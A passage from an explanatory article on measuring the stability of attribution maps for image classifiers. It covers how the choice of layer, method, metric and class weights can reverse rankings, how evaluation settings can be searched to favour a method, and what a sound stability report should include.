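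The choice of layer can have the same effect. A 16-pixel shift moves the content by half a cell in a 7×7 layer and by one cell in an earlier 14×14 layer. If a map has one active cell and can only move in whole cells, its aligned cosine similarity is 0.71 in the 7×7 layer and 1 in the 14×14 layer. If two identical classifiers were compared using maps from these different layers, the one with the map from the earlier layer would therefore rank higher.

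The size of the change can also reverse a ranking. In Raatikainen and Rahtu's tests, Grad-CAM was slightly more stable for ViT-B/32 than for ResNet50 on video frames but much less stable on zoomed crops.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show a reversal caused by the attribution method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps partway through training with its maps near the end, after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. The two maps come from different versions of the classifier, so the comparison measures change across training, not under image transformations.

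| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

The most stable network by IoU is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. A developer who published only the LayerCAM result could present InceptionV3 as the best choice.

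The similarity measure matters even more in this table. With both attribution methods, correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to IoU. This could be because Elangovan and Ting computed IoU on all pixels above 20% of the map's range, and regions that large can overlap by chance. For instance, two unrelated regions that each cover 87.5% of the image have an IoU of 0.78.

The reversal between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ also depends on the class weights. The study gives rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, supplies more than half of each average. With these weights, InceptionV3 leads by 0.078 under LayerCAM, but the paper also reports an unweighted difference of 0.019 with a negligible effect size. If we leave out tuberculosis and keep the other weights in proportion, DenseNet201 leads under LayerCAM too, by 0.79 to 0.78. The example supports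 Elangovan and Ting's general warning but is weak evidence that InceptionV3 is the more stable network under LayerCAM.

### Choosing settings to make a method win

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched deliberately for favourable settings. They tested faithfulness with pixel removal, using three options for how many pixels to remove at a time, three for what to put in their place, and the choice of whether to rescale the maps. That makes 18 combinations, all built from options common in the literature. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of three attribution methods come first:

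| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **43.5** | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Plain gradients | 25.9 | **19.6** | 20.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | **19.6** |

Lower scores are better, and bold marks the best score in each row. On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with a blur instead of random noise was enough to move LRP from last place to first. The top rank was harder to change on ImageNet, where plain gradients had the best score whichever method the search favoured.

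Wickstrøm and colleagues left stability measures to future work, but a stability test involves at least as many choices. Suppose a tester compares two equally stable methods in 20 settings, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious difference. If the settings were independent, the chance of at least one spurious difference would be 64%. Real settings overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only one comparison can't correct for the other 19.

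They propose ranking the methods in every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. On ImageNet, this put plain gradients last of the three methods, although they had ranked first in all three searches. Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one lucky combination, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and the ranks change if another method is added to the comparison.

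The LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), takes a similar approach on a larger scale. According to Elangovan and Ting, it covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and shows that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. But in the benchmark's own check, its five best methods still performed well under other reasonable settings. Rankings can therefore stay stable under moderate changes to the settings even when metrics disagree.

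It makes sense to test whether each metric works before averaging it with others. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus for this purpose. A tester can run a simple check of this kind on a stability score. The score should hardly change when the random seed changes, and it should fall sharply when the second map in each pair comes from an unrelated image. If it barely falls, it can't distinguish stable maps from unstable ones.

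### When one method is enough

A score for a single attribution method can still be valid if the claim is limited to that method. Suppose a hospital's software always shows Grad-CAM maps from one layer of one fixed network. The hospital needs to know whether those maps stay stable when a patient lies at a slightly different angle, and the stability of LayerCAM is irrelevant to that question.

Elangovan and Ting accept such claims if they name the method. They object to inferring "this classifier's explanations are stable" from "this method's maps are stable", and they want medical device makers to specify the attribution method in regulatory submissions. If the supplier replaces Grad-CAM with another method, the old score no longer applies.

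### What a stability report should contain

The tester should fix the settings before seeing any results and publish them: the classifier, the attribution method and its layer, the class the maps explain, the transformations, the alignment, the filter, the similarity measures and any thresholds. For SmoothGrad and similar methods, the settings also include the noise strength, the number of copies and the random seed. If the tester tries other settings later, they should report all of them.

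A report should plot results against the size of each transformation, with retention alongside. If the maps are averaged, a second curve for single maps shows how much of the score comes from averaging. If the classifier was trained for consistency, the test should include a transformation and an attribution method that the training did not use. The report should also give the classifier's accuracy with and without that training.

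The report also needs the spread across images, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every image scores 0.8, or that a fifth of them score 0 and the rest score 1. Bansal and colleagues found that average accuracy scores for explanations hid large changes in individual maps.

Confidence intervals must allow for copies of the same image tending to give similar results. Suppose a test uses 200 images with 50 copies each, the similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and scores for copies of the same image have a correlation of 0.6. Treating all 10,000 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.003 around the mean. The correct interval is ±0.016, because the comparisons contain only as much information as about 330 independent ones. An easy way to correct for this is to average the scores for each image and compute the interval from the 200 averages. If several images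 come from one patient, the tester should average by patient instead.

A report of stability scores should also include control maps and a faithfulness test, using the same images and processing as for the real maps. It should give separate results for stability, localisation and faithfulness, including any results that conflict.

Any claim about a classifier in general needs at least two attribution methods that work in different ways, such as Grad-CAM and a method that covers parts of the image. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are a weak pair because both weight the same feature maps by gradients. A claim about a type of classifier also needs several networks. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic an image seems to people. Among the networks that predicted well, maps were typically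 stable when the same architecture was retrained with a new random seed. Maps from different architectures among these networks generally agreed only weakly, even when their predictions were about equally good.
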